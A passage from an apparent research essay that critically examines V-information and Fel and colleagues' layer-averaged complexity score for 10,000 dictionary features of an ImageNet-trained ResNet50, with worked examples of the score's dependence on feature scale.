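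Fixing the variance also prevents the surprising result in the last example. The loss without the input is the same for every family that allows μ to be any constant, so a richer set of prediction functions can raise the score but cannot lower it. Almudévar and Ortega prove the corresponding result for R². They also tested it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The score rose for every pair as they widened the family from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all linear maps with a constant.

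### How one hidden unit creates usable information

In the three-bit example, A and W XOR X each have a variance of 0.25, so the highest possible score for either is 0.25. From the raw bits, a linear decoder scores 0.25 on A and 0 on W XOR X.

Adding the hidden unit h = max(0, W + X − 1) to the raw bits raises the second score to 0.25, because W XOR X = W + X − 2h.

| What the linear decoder receives | A | X | W XOR X |
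|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bits (A, W, X) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h alone | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Raw bits and h | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recoded bits (W XOR X, W, A) | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, h alone explains only a third of the variance in W XOR X, because W XOR X must be 0 when h is 1 but can be either 0 or 1 when h is 0. So h is not just a copy of the hard feature. The last row uses the invertible recoding from earlier, which makes W XOR X as easy to read as A. But X is now the XOR of the first two entries, so its score falls from 0.25 to 0. A layer can therefore make a feature unreadable for a linear decoder without destroying any Shannon information. Adding h while keeping the original bits doesn't make any feature harder to read, and a residual connection works similarly.

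The data processing inequality, I(t(x); z) ≤ I(x; z) for any function t, prevents mutual information from rising like this. V-information violates the inequality when t computes h. To use the same linear family before and after, we can write the raw input as (A, W, X, 0) and let t replace the final 0 with h. V-information then rises from 0 to 0.25. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Xu and colleagues never explicitly prove that V-information can violate the inequality, but this example proves it for linear decoders.

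Shannon's theorem still holds, because it applies to an unlimited decoder. If a rule r predicts z from t(x), then the combined rule "compute t(x), then apply r" predicts z equally well from x. An unlimited decoder of x can use this combined rule, so it never does worse than a decoder of t(x). A linear decoder of the raw bits can't use it here, because the combined rule is W + X − 2·max(0, W + X − 1), which is not linear. The inequality also holds for V-information whenever V contains the combined rule for every r it allows on t(x).

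This also explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that useful processing violates the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Checklist* that it does not, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The first claim is about V-information, and the second is about Shannon information.

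Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in short videos of moving digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to recover the order of the frames. When they restricted the decoder to PixelCNN++, a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel, they could use V-information to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. However, V-information changed less regularly with the distance between frames than in videos with random motion.

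### Estimating it from samples

In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs, so researchers estimate V-information from N sampled pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ). The simplest estimate, Î_V, replaces both expected losses with averages over the sample and finds the best rules in V for those averages. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on its error. If every log-probability that the rules assign lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

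|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·R_N(V) + 2B·√(2 log(1/δ) / N).

The last term covers ordinary sampling error and shrinks as N grows. R_N(V) is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its rules can fit noise. Each sampled pair gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and R_N(V) is the average strength of the match between those signs and the log-probabilities of the rule that fits them best. For many restricted families, R_N(V) falls in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound.

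If V contains every rule, the estimation error may not fall at all as the sample grows. Suppose z is a fair coin flip unrelated to the image x, and no image appears twice in the sample. An unrestricted decoder can memorise the outcome for each image, so its loss on the sample is zero. The estimate is then one bit, although the true value is zero. Restricting V therefore helps with estimation as well as with measuring difficulty.

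The guarantee is conservative. Xu and colleagues work it out for linear decoders with bounded weights and a fixed variance of 1. For feature A in the three-bit example, their formula requires more than a million samples to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 98% confidence, even though only eight different inputs exist.

Linear decoders can still overfit. A regression on 2,048 activations, fitted to 20,000 images, explains on average about 10% of the variance of a feature that is pure noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid this bias by fitting the rules on one set of examples and measuring the losses on another. But the fitted rule may do worse than the best rule in V. They saw this with four language models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. After ten passes through the training data, estimated V-information was at its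 lowest for all four models, while accuracy on new pairs had barely dropped. The models still mostly picked the right answer but gave it a lower probability.

Training a neural network may also fail to find the best rule, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas least squares always finds the best linear rule for its sample. A low estimate from a richer family may therefore mean only that training missed a good rule, as with Ren and colleagues' disentanglers.

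Finzi and colleagues object to the definition because V limits the computation needed to apply a rule but not the computation needed to find it. For example, if V contains every network with one hidden layer of 32 units, the parity of 32 random bits has the highest possible V-information, even though the network that computes it would be hard to find by training. Finzi and colleagues prefer a single limit on the total computation for training and prediction. Their criticism matters less for linear decoders, because the best linear rule takes little computation to find.

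### What a layer adds to a baseline

A high score for a layer does not show that the network made the feature easier to read, because the feature may have been just as easy to read from the input. One correction is to subtract the input's score from the layer's. This is common in studies of language models, where the baseline is often the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context.

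*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the subtraction can mislead. For example, let z = 2A + (W XOR X), and suppose a layer contains only W XOR X. A linear decoder scores 1 on the raw bits, from the 2A term, and 0.25 on the layer. The difference of −0.75 suggests that the layer adds nothing useful, even though it contains exactly the part of z that a linear decoder cannot get from the raw bits.

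Their alternative, conditional V-information, gives the baseline b to the decoder in both cases:

I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z | b) = H_V(z | b) − H_V(z | b, f_ℓ(x)).

To estimate how much a layer adds to a baseline, researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer's activations, then subtract the second probe's loss from the first's. In the example, the baseline scores 1 and the two together score 1.25, so the layer adds 0.25. Optional ignorance now has to apply to each source separately, so the decoder can ignore the layer while still using the baseline. This ensures the result is never negative.

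Conditional V-information can also be higher than a layer's score on its own. The hidden unit h scores only 0.083 for W XOR X by itself, but it adds the full 0.25 when W and X are given. Shannon's version, I(f_ℓ(x); z | x), is zero for every layer and every feature, because x determines both the feature and the activations. Conditional V-information with the raw input as the baseline measures how much of the feature the network's computation has made readable.

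Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the language models ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear probes with the uncontextualised word layer as the baseline. Earlier work had found that part-of-speech information declines in later layers. In ELMo, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. Much of the apparent decline came from the later layer losing information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplies. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the word layer also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, however, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

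### The choice of V

The main objection to V-information is that its value depends on V, which the researcher chooses. If V contains only constant guesses, every feature scores zero. If V is rich enough to predict both A and W XOR X perfectly, the two features get the same score. Giving a linear decoder the product WX as an extra input is enough, because W XOR X = W + X − 2WX.

Which of two features is harder can depend on the choice of V, even when the choices are all reasonable. Suppose the input is 32 independent fair bits. One feature is the share of bits that equal 1, and the other is the XOR of the first two bits. A linear decoder predicts the share perfectly but cannot predict the XOR at all. A decoder that can compute any function of any two bits predicts the XOR perfectly but explains only 2/32 of the variance of the share.

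Xu and colleagues found a practical example in fairness research, where researchers train representations to hide a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, representations that hid the attribute from one family of neural networks often let another family recover it. A low score for one V is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is hard to recover in general.

The usual reply is that choosing V makes the observer's limits explicit. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately do not say which family is correct. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice a "crucial design freedom". They also argue that standard measures of similarity between layers depend on an unstated predictive family. In their experiments on simple fully connected networks, two popular measures, CKA and RSA, closely tracked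 a score based on rotations and rescaling, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91.

I find the reply convincing as a defence of the definition, since the recoding argument showed that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. But it does not help anyone choose V for a photograph. With a linear decoder of raw pixels, nearly every interesting feature would score close to zero, while a very deep network might predict almost all of them. Fel and colleagues keep the decoder linear and apply it to each layer of a trained network in turn, so the layers provide a series of increasingly powerful families.

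## A complexity score for 10,000 features of an image network

Fel and colleagues trained their ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained it for 90 epochs, or passes through the photographs, with a learning rate of 0.7 that dropped by a factor of 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The trained network correctly classified 78.9% of ImageNet's separate validation images, which is about normal for a ResNet50. The team studied this one network in detail so that differences between architectures could not affect the comparison between features.

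### Extracting the features

The features come from the last layer before the output. There the network has reduced an image to a 7-by-7 grid, with 2,048 activations at each of the 49 positions. Fel and colleagues treat each position as a separate example, which turns 1.2 million images into about 58 million lists of 2,048 numbers. If these lists are the rows of a matrix F, non-negative matrix factorization looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to F:

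(Z, D) = argmin over Z ≥ 0, D ≥ 0 of ‖F − ZD‖.

The directions in D and the coefficients in Z cannot contain negative numbers, so directions can add to one another but never cancel. This constraint suits a network with ReLU units, whose activations are never negative. Fel and colleagues used the block coordinate descent solver from the scikit-learn software library, which improves one block of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. They set the stopping tolerance to 10⁻⁴.

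The dictionary has ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, or 10,000 in total. The paper's formula describes a single joint factorization, but there are good reasons to factorize each class separately. CRAFT, the method this one is based on, works class by class. A joint factorization would need a coefficient table with nearly 600 billion entries. It would also have a trivial solution, because a dictionary with one direction per neuron reproduces non-negative activations perfectly and leaves 7,952 directions unused. The formula doesn't favour a more interesting dictionary over that one. When each class is factorized separately, the solver has only ten directions for 2,048 neurons, so it has to combine neurons that are often active together.

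Once D is fixed, solving the minimization given earlier (non-negative least squares) gives the feature values z for any new image. When Fel and colleagues replaced the original activations with the reconstructions zD, the network's predictions matched the original ones more than 99% of the time. The features therefore keep nearly everything that the network uses to classify. This agreement is weaker evidence that they are the right features, since the trivial dictionary of single neurons would give 100% agreement.

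Fel and colleagues acknowledge that another extraction method might produce features with different properties. They chose matrix factorization because an earlier comparison found that it balances sparsity, reconstruction error and stability well. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* instead used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in the image model DINOv2. That method limits how many features can be active at once and requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

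### Probing the layers

To score a feature z, Fel and colleagues take 20,000 validation images and fit a separate linear probe at each successive layer, f₁ to f_n. The V-information at each layer is Var(z)·R², as derived above. The layer-averaged complexity score is

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n)·[I_V(f₁(x) → z) + … + I_V(f_n(x) → z)].

Subtracting the average from 1 makes higher scores mean greater complexity. All 10,000 features share the same inputs at a given layer, so one least-squares computation per layer can fit all the probes.

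The paper omits some details needed to repeat this. It does not list the layers in the average, though the outputs of ResNet50's 16 residual blocks are a natural choice. More importantly, it does not explain how to turn a layer's grid of activations into an input for the probe. The first block outputs a 56-by-56 grid with 256 channels, or about 800,000 numbers, and the last block outputs about 100,000. With more numbers than images, ordinary least squares can usually fit any feature perfectly, even random noise, which would make every R² equal to 1.

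One solution is to average each channel over all positions, which leaves 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Overfitting would still raise R² more at the later layers, whose probes have more inputs, so R² should be measured on images left out of the fit. But averaging discards position. For example, the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image is a linear function of the pixels, but it can't be computed from the average brightness of the whole image.

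### A four-layer example

In a hypothetical network with four layers and two features, each with a variance of 1, a linear probe can read the first feature perfectly from every layer, while the second becomes readable gradually.

| | Variance | R² at layers 1 to 4 | Average V-information | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
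| First feature, halved | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, the feature that takes more layers gets the higher score, as intended. For a feature that goes from unreadable to perfectly readable in one step, K is the share of layers before that step. If the step comes at the last of four layers, K is 0.75.

According to the formula and the paper's appendix, a score of 0 means that a feature is fully available and 1 means that it is not available. Fel and colleagues reverse this in the sentence directly after the formula, where they write that a higher score means that the feature is "readily accessible", and a lower one that it emerges only at the end, if at all. Their description would be true of the average V-information before they subtract it from 1.

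Also, because K is an average, features that develop differently can have the same K. R² values of 0, 0, 1, 1 give K = 0.5, and so do values of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1. In the first case, the whole feature appears at the third layer. In the second, a third of its variance is explained at the first layer and the rest only at the last. Ren and colleagues' profiles would differ between these two cases.

K also depends on which layers are averaged. If the average included four more layers from which a probe could read both features perfectly, the second feature's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.275, even though the network would compute the feature the same way. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same network and the same list of layers.

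### Why the scale of a feature matters

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that K changes when a feature is rescaled. Halving the first feature reduces its variance from 1 to 0.25. A probe can still read it perfectly from every layer, but its V-information is now 0.25 at each, so K rises from 0 to 0.75. This easy feature now scores as harder than the second feature, which has a K of 0.55. Doubling the first feature instead would give it a variance of 4 and a K of −3.

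This matters for dictionary coefficients because the factorization does not fix their scale. If we double a direction and halve its coefficients, the product ZD, and so the fit, stays the same. A feature's variance therefore depends partly on how long the solver happened to make its direction.

Even if all directions had the same length, rare features would tend to have low variance. A feature that equals 1 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.01, so its K is at least 0.99 however easy it is to compute. With ten directions for each of 1,000 classes, many features may be about this rare. This could also distort comparisons between complexity and importance. Fel and colleagues note that more frequent features are more important to the network's output, other things equal. Without standardization, rare features would therefore tend to look both complex and unimportant,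 even if they were no harder to compute.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Fel and colleagues argue that Var(z) is close to 1 because the input data have a variance of 1 and residual connections and batch normalization tend to preserve this scale. (Batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance.) In the final version, they still say that the variance is typically around 1, or less with another kind of normalization, but add that K "is not strictly bounded". They report that in practice the scores fell between 0 and 1.

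The argument is weak for dictionary coefficients. Normalization helps control activation size, but a coefficient's variance also depends on the length of its direction and how often the feature is active. Scores between 0 and 1 do not show that the variances were equal either, because any variance between 0 and 1 produces a score in that range.

Fel and colleagues do not mention standardizing the features before scoring them. Readers of the published version cannot settle the question from the code, because they state in the checklist that it was not available at submission. The remark about bounds suggests that they did not standardize the features. If every feature had a variance of exactly 1, K would be one minus the average R², which always lies between 0 and 1 on the images used for fitting if the least-squares fit includes a constant term. Anyone repeating the method should divide each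 feature by its standard deviation first, which would give both versions of the first feature in the table a K of 0.

### Is each layer the best for its depth?

Fel and colleagues want K to measure the complexity of the mapping from x to z, and not just to describe one network. To do this, they imagine a series of predictive families, V₁ ⊂ V₂ ⊂ … ⊂ V_n, in which V_ℓ allows ℓ layers of computation followed by a linear probe. They then assume that

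I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z) = I_{V_ℓ}(x → z).

The assumption is that a linear probe on layer ℓ of the trained network predicts z as well as any rule in V_ℓ. This would be true by definition if V_ℓ contained only linear probes on that layer as trained, so the assumption is substantive only if V_ℓ also contains rules that the first ℓ layers could compute with different weights.

They find the assumption reasonable because a classifier learns to "linearize" its training set. Its output layer is linear, so the earlier layers have to transform the images until a linear rule can separate the classes. They argue it makes sense for each layer to make features as easy as possible to read with a linear probe.

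I think this argument supports the assumption only loosely. Training rewards the network for separating the classes at the output, but doesn't directly reward an intermediate layer for making any particular feature readable early. A layer must also divide a limited number of units among thousands of features, so it can't be the best layer for all of them at once.

The three-bit example shows the effect of sharing a layer. Suppose each layer of a network keeps everything from the layer before and adds one ReLU unit. The first layer adds max(0, W + X − 1), and the second adds max(0, A + W − 1). A linear probe can read W XOR X from every layer, but A XOR W only from the second layer onwards. With four layers and standardized features, K is 0 for W XOR X and 0.25 for A XOR W. Yet the two functions are equally hard, since swapping the names of A and X turns one into the other. If the network added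 its units in the opposite order, the scores would swap.

When the assumption fails, K overstates a feature's complexity. The trained layer is only one way to use ℓ layers, so a probe on it can match the best rule in V_ℓ but cannot beat it. Because this can only lower the measured V-information, it can only raise K. This holds for the true values, but overfitting can push an estimated K down. Fel and colleagues give the example of a feature that is best computed through intermediate steps that a linear probe can't read but that make the feature easier to decode later. Other weights might give a better prediction at the middle layer and a worse one at the end.

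The families must also be nested, meaning that a decoder with an extra layer can still do everything it could do without it. The layers of real networks do not always behave this way. For example, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test how well each layer of several image models separates a figure from its background. The middle layers gave the best results in most of the models, and in some, performance on natural images dropped in later layers.

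Fel and colleagues' features come from the last layer, so they are less likely to disappear by the end, but they can still become harder to read in the middle layers. A feature with R² values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 gets a K of 0.25, even though a probe could read it perfectly from the first layer. Replacing each R² with the highest value up to that layer would give a K of 0, which is closer to the idea of nested families.

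Fel and colleagues concede that the assumption is "clearly violated" early in training, when the network represents some complex features in a more complicated way than necessary. This is expected, since a network starts with random weights and needs time to organize its layers. It also makes K harder to compare between epochs, because a falling score could mean that the network's features have become easier functions of the image, or that the network has found a shorter way to compute features that were never very hard.

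### Why R² may stay below 1 at the last layer

A linear probe on the last layer may not recover the features perfectly, even though they come from that layer, because non-negative least squares makes z a nonlinear function of the activations. The method sets some coefficients to zero and fits the others by ordinary least squares. Among images where the same coefficients are non-zero, z is linear in the activations. But the set of non-zero coefficients changes from image to image, so the full function consists of many linear pieces.

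A layer with two activations, a and b, is enough to show this. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than there are activations, so there are many ways to reproduce (a, b) exactly. One uses only the first two directions, with coefficients a and b. Another uses the shared direction (1, 1) as much as possible, giving it a coefficient of min(a, b) and the first direction a coefficient of max(0, a − b).

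If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe predicts the first direction's coefficient with an R² of 1 in the first solution but 0.75 in the second. In a four-layer network, this drop at the last layer alone would raise K by about 0.06 for a standardized feature. The increase comes from how the features were extracted, not from extra computation by the network.

Both solutions have zero error, so minimizing the error does not determine which one a solver returns. Fel and colleagues point out that the problem is convex, which ensures that a solver can find a minimum, but there may be several. With 10,000 directions for 2,048 activations, the value of a feature can depend on the solver. Anyone repeating the method should specify the solver or add a rule for breaking ties. For example, a small penalty on the sum of the coefficients would select the second solution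 here.

### What K measures

K measures how late this particular ResNet50 makes a feature readable to a linear probe on photographs like those in ImageNet. It does not measure how hard g is to compute on every possible input, because the probes only have to work on such photographs.

K would measure how difficult g is for networks of this shape to compute on ImageNet photographs only if every layer were the best possible for its depth. Without that assumption, K for a standardized feature is an upper limit on this difficulty, much as the length of a known program is an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. A low K is therefore stronger evidence that a feature is easy than a high K is that it is hard. If a probe can read a feature from the early layers, a short computation of that feature exists, because the network has performed it. A feature that a probe can read only from the last layers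 may be hard, or this network may compute it late.

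## What the scored features showed

Fel and colleagues computed K for all 10,000 features, then compared it with what the features respond to, how they pass through the network, when the network learns them and how much its decisions depend on them. They found that the network learns simple features first and that its decisions depend most on them. If they did not standardize the features, differences in variance could produce parts of this pattern.

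### From sky to whiskers

Because 10,000 features are too many to inspect by eye, Fel and colleagues grouped similar directions in the dictionary with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. They averaged K within each of the 150 clusters and chose 30, ranging from the simplest to the most complex, to examine more closely. For each of the 30, they generated images that strongly activate it.

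The simple clusters responded to sky, sea, grass, lines, watermarks and blurred backgrounds (bokeh). Clusters of medium complexity detected low-resolution images, trademarks and people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. The complex clusters included detectors for ears and curves, and the most complex detected whiskers and insect legs. Image networks are known to have trouble following thin filaments like these.

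This order is plausible, since sky can be recognized mostly by its colour and an insect's leg by its shape. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues find that animal features tend to have higher K, and suggest that telling similar animals apart takes precise detectors. But animal features are also rare. Whiskers, for example, appear in photographs of only a few classes, while sky and grass appear in many. Rarity raises an unstandardized K, so the order may partly reflect how common the features are. Frequency is unlikely to explain all of it, since watermarks are probably much rarer than sky and still scored as simple.

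The position of curves is surprising because *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, an image network with the architecture of language models. The two findings may concern different kinds of features, since an early detector can respond to a small arc within one patch, while a feature in ResNet50's last layer may respond to larger curves in particular surroundings.

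Names that people give to features can also be wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 377 people who tried to locate or describe what features in six vision transformers respond to. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they were worst at locating what those features respond to, and their descriptions of them agreed least.

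### Two routes through the network

At each residual connection in ResNet50, Fel and colleagues distinguish the residual branch, which carries a block's input forward, from the main branch, which adds the block's computation. For the 100 features with the lowest K and the 100 with the highest, they measured at every block how closely each branch resembled the final feature values.

Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two descriptions of the same images by checking whether they make the same pairs of images similar. For a single feature z, the usual linear version has a simple form. Let the layer's principal components (uncorrelated directions that together capture all its variance) have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let rᵢ be the correlation between z and the i-th component. Then

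CKA = (λ₁r₁² + λ₂r₂² + …) / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

R² = r₁² + r₂² + …

R² treats all components equally, while CKA gives more weight to those with more variance. Suppose a layer has two components, with variances of 9 and 1. A linear probe can read either one perfectly, so R² is 1 for both. But CKA is 0.99 if z is the first component and only 0.11 if z is the second.

A feature can therefore be readable even when its CKA is low. *IRIS* (2026) found that a linear probe could read the orientation of a pattern from vision transformers with a score above 95% at every layer tested, even at layers where orientation no longer dominated the similarities between images.

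For simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block on. Fel and colleagues say the residual connections "teleport" these features to the end. For complex features, similarity to the final values built up gradually in both branches.

Part of this result follows from how the features were chosen, because a feature with a low K has to be readable fairly early. The comparison between branches also shows that the network mostly carries these features forward instead of computing them again. "Teleport" is a little strong, though. In four of ResNet50's 16 blocks, the residual branch applies a learned linear map because the number of channels changes, so the network has to learn to preserve the feature there.

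CKA divides out the variance of z, so a small scale of z cannot directly lower the score. A feature that activates often and strongly may still score higher, because it probably contributes more to the layer's high-variance components.

Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with V-information on another ResNet50, from the Keras software library, using a new dictionary built from validation images. The overall trend was the same. The main branch carried much of the information about simple features in early blocks and less in later ones, while information about complex features accumulated in both branches. Simple features also had more V-information throughout, but a larger variance would produce the same difference.

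### When features become readable in training

To find out when the network learned each feature, Fel and colleagues kept the final features fixed and went back through the 90 epochs of training. At each epoch i, they measured how well a linear probe could read the feature from the layer just before the output, f_n⁽ⁱ⁾. They then averaged over epochs:

Λ = 1 − (1/90)·[I_V(f_n⁽¹⁾(x) → z) + … + I_V(f_n⁽⁹⁰⁾(x) → z)].

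A low Λ means a probe could read the feature from early in training. The correlation between K and Λ was close to 0.5, so features that become readable only in the network's later layers also tend to become readable late in training.

Variance could cause much of this correlation. Let v be a feature's variance, a its average R² over layers and b its average R² over epochs. Then

K = 1 − v·a and Λ = 1 − v·b.

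Both scores contain v, so they are correlated whenever v differs between features, even if a and b are unrelated. Suppose v, a and b are independent, and each has a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of its mean. The correlation between K and Λ is then 1/(2 + c²). For c = 0.3 this is 0.48, almost exactly the correlation Fel and colleagues found, although in this example a feature's depth is unrelated to when the network learns it.

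The example shows only that the correlation could be an artefact. If all the features had nearly the same variance, as Fel and colleagues suggest, v could not be causing the correlation. Recomputing the correlation between a and b alone would show whether it is an artefact.

Evidence from language models, based on a different measure, supports the same order. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. To follow each feature over time, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for many snapshots. The length of a feature's direction at a snapshot shows how strongly the feature is present there.

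Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, based on the texts that activated them most. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002). Neither the rating nor the time of the peak depends on the feature's scale, so this result avoids the problem with K and Λ. But the correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in peak time. A pattern that a language model rates as complex may also still be easy to compute.

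Ge and colleagues also followed some well-understood features in a larger Pythia model. Features that respond to the previous word or word fragment (token) arose around training steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a token has appeared before and help predict that whatever followed it last time will follow it again, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order has a computational reason, since earlier research found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-token mechanism.

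*Sometimes less is more* (2026) predicts, but does not measure, a high correlation between measures of simplicity, including V-information, outside specially constructed functions. If the prediction is right, the ratings are a reasonable substitute for K.

### Which features the network uses

The network's output layer is linear, which makes it easy to work out how much each feature contributes. Let y be the score that the network gives to the class it predicts. Apart from a constant and a small reconstruction error,

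y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀z₁₀₀₀₀,

where wᵢ combines the feature's direction with the output weights for that class. Fel and colleagues define the importance of a feature as the average size of its contribution:

Γ(zᵢ) = E|(∂y/∂zᵢ)·zᵢ| = E|wᵢzᵢ|.

The absolute value matters because a feature can also affect a decision by lowering a class's score. Many important features in the study inhibited a class in this way, and most of them were simple.

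After the first epoch, important features occurred at all levels of complexity. By the end of training, simple features were generally the most important. Fel and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias develops during training.

Differences in variance could also contribute to this result, because how often and how strongly a feature is active affects both K and importance. The dictionary's arbitrary scale changes K but not the contribution wᵢzᵢ, so it adds noise to the comparison but no particular trend. The table shows four hypothetical features with the same weight, w = 1, and the same average R² of 0.6. Each has a fixed value when active and is otherwise zero.

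| Active on | Value when active | Variance | K | Importance | K if standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 10% of images | 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% of images | 2 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% of images | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

A probe can read all four features equally well, but the features with lower K are more important. This trend comes entirely from the arithmetic, not from any bias toward simple features in the example network.

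The first-epoch result is evidence that arithmetic doesn't fully explain the trend in ResNet50. The same formulas apply at both epochs, so variance alone should have produced a trend at the first epoch too, unless the features' variances were more alike then.

Even if K were standardized, importance would still depend on prevalence (how often a feature occurs), as Fel and colleagues themselves note. For example, suppose a whisker detector is active on 0.5% of images and adds 5 points to the class score each time, while a grass detector is active on 20% and adds 0.5. The grass detector's importance is 0.1 (20% × 0.5) and the whisker detector's is only 0.025 (0.5% × 5), even though the whisker detector adds ten times as much to the score when it is active.

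This may explain why the paper's main text says that complex features tend to be less important, while an appendix describes animal features, which tend to be complex, as the ones that "drive classification". Both can be true if animal features determine the classification of a few kinds of image and contribute nothing to the rest.

Prevalence may also affect how the network learns. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that common patterns in nature happen to be simple. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found that features for physics, mathematics and law appeared earlier in the training of a Pythia model than features for history and chemistry. They suggest that numerical, symbolic and formal language is common in the training text. To separate the effects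 of simplicity and prevalence in ResNet50, one could standardize the features and compare simple and complex ones that are active equally often.

In language models, importance can shift in the other direction. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) measured how much features affected Pythia's output at several points in training. Low-level and uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for high-level grammatical patterns emerged and became stronger. This doesn't directly contradict Fel and colleagues, because features were classed as low-level or high-level by what they respond to, and a probe might still read a grammar detector from an early layer.

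### Do important features move to earlier layers?

Fel and colleagues then extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. The average K of all features rose quickly at first and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1% fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into layers closer to the input.

The most important 1% is a different group of 100 features at each epoch, so the falling average does not show that any particular feature moved. The network could have started relying on other features that were simple from the start. The important features could also have become more common or more strongly active, which would lower their K without making them easier to read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence may partly explain the fall. A direct test would be to probe every layer for the same set of features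 at every epoch.

Fel and colleagues also compare training to Levin's universal search. The search adds longer and longer programs to a pool and runs them all in parallel until one produces the required output. It therefore favours programs that are both short and fast, which are the ones with low Levin complexity. They suggest that the network likewise finds shorter computations for the features it uses most.

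However, training changes one network in small steps rather than running through a list of programs, so it isn't guaranteed to find a short computation. Moving a feature to an earlier layer also saves no running time, because ResNet50 runs all its blocks on every image. A better reason for important features to move earlier would be that more of the later blocks could then use them. The analogy adds a hypothesis about the direction of training, but the data don't test it separately from the fall in K.

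*Layer by Layer* (2025) provides indirect evidence about sedimentation. It found that the earliest layers of Pythia changed very little after the first phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. If image networks behave the same way, important features could keep moving within the middle of the network but would have less room to build up close to the input.

Stecher, Radovanović and Sikimić (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found that features in two small Pythia models emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 long-lived features formed a stable core around which the rest were organised. The pattern of when features were active at the start of training alone distinguished future core features from others in four out of five cases. If ResNet50's important features also settle this early,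 the top 1% of features would be a fairly stable group, and the sedimentation account would be more convincing. But a core feature does not necessarily have a large effect on the model's output.

### Removing features and adding noise

Most complex features had little importance individually. When Fel and colleagues removed more and more of them, starting with the most complex, the network's performance dropped noticeably. They call these "support features", which matter little alone but a great deal together. (Confusingly, another appendix uses the same term for simple features such as grass and waves.)

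This drop is consistent with the importance scores, because many small contributions can add up. If 1,000 features each add 0.01 to a class score, removing all of them lowers it by 10. Removing complex features may also do the most damage on rare kinds of images, which have little effect on an average. Showing that complexity itself matters would require comparing the drop with the effect of removing simple features of the same total importance.

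The values of complex features also varied more when Fel and colleagues added random noise to the pixels. They tested 2,000 images, using 100 samples of noise at each of three strengths.

Differences in scale would tend to produce the opposite result. Halving a feature raises its K but cuts its variation under noise to a quarter. If complex features were just simple features on a smaller scale, they should have looked more stable. Of all the results, this one is the hardest to explain by variance alone. (*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the same scale problem for whole networks: measures based on how much the output changes can't reliably tell a complex network from a simple one with large outputs.)

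Fel and colleagues also tested whether information about a feature survives when part of the layer is missing. They hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the neurons, then divided the feature's CKA with the remaining activations by its CKA with the full layer. A ratio near 1 means the remaining neurons still carry the information, so the layer stores it redundantly. Complex features were stored less redundantly than simple ones.

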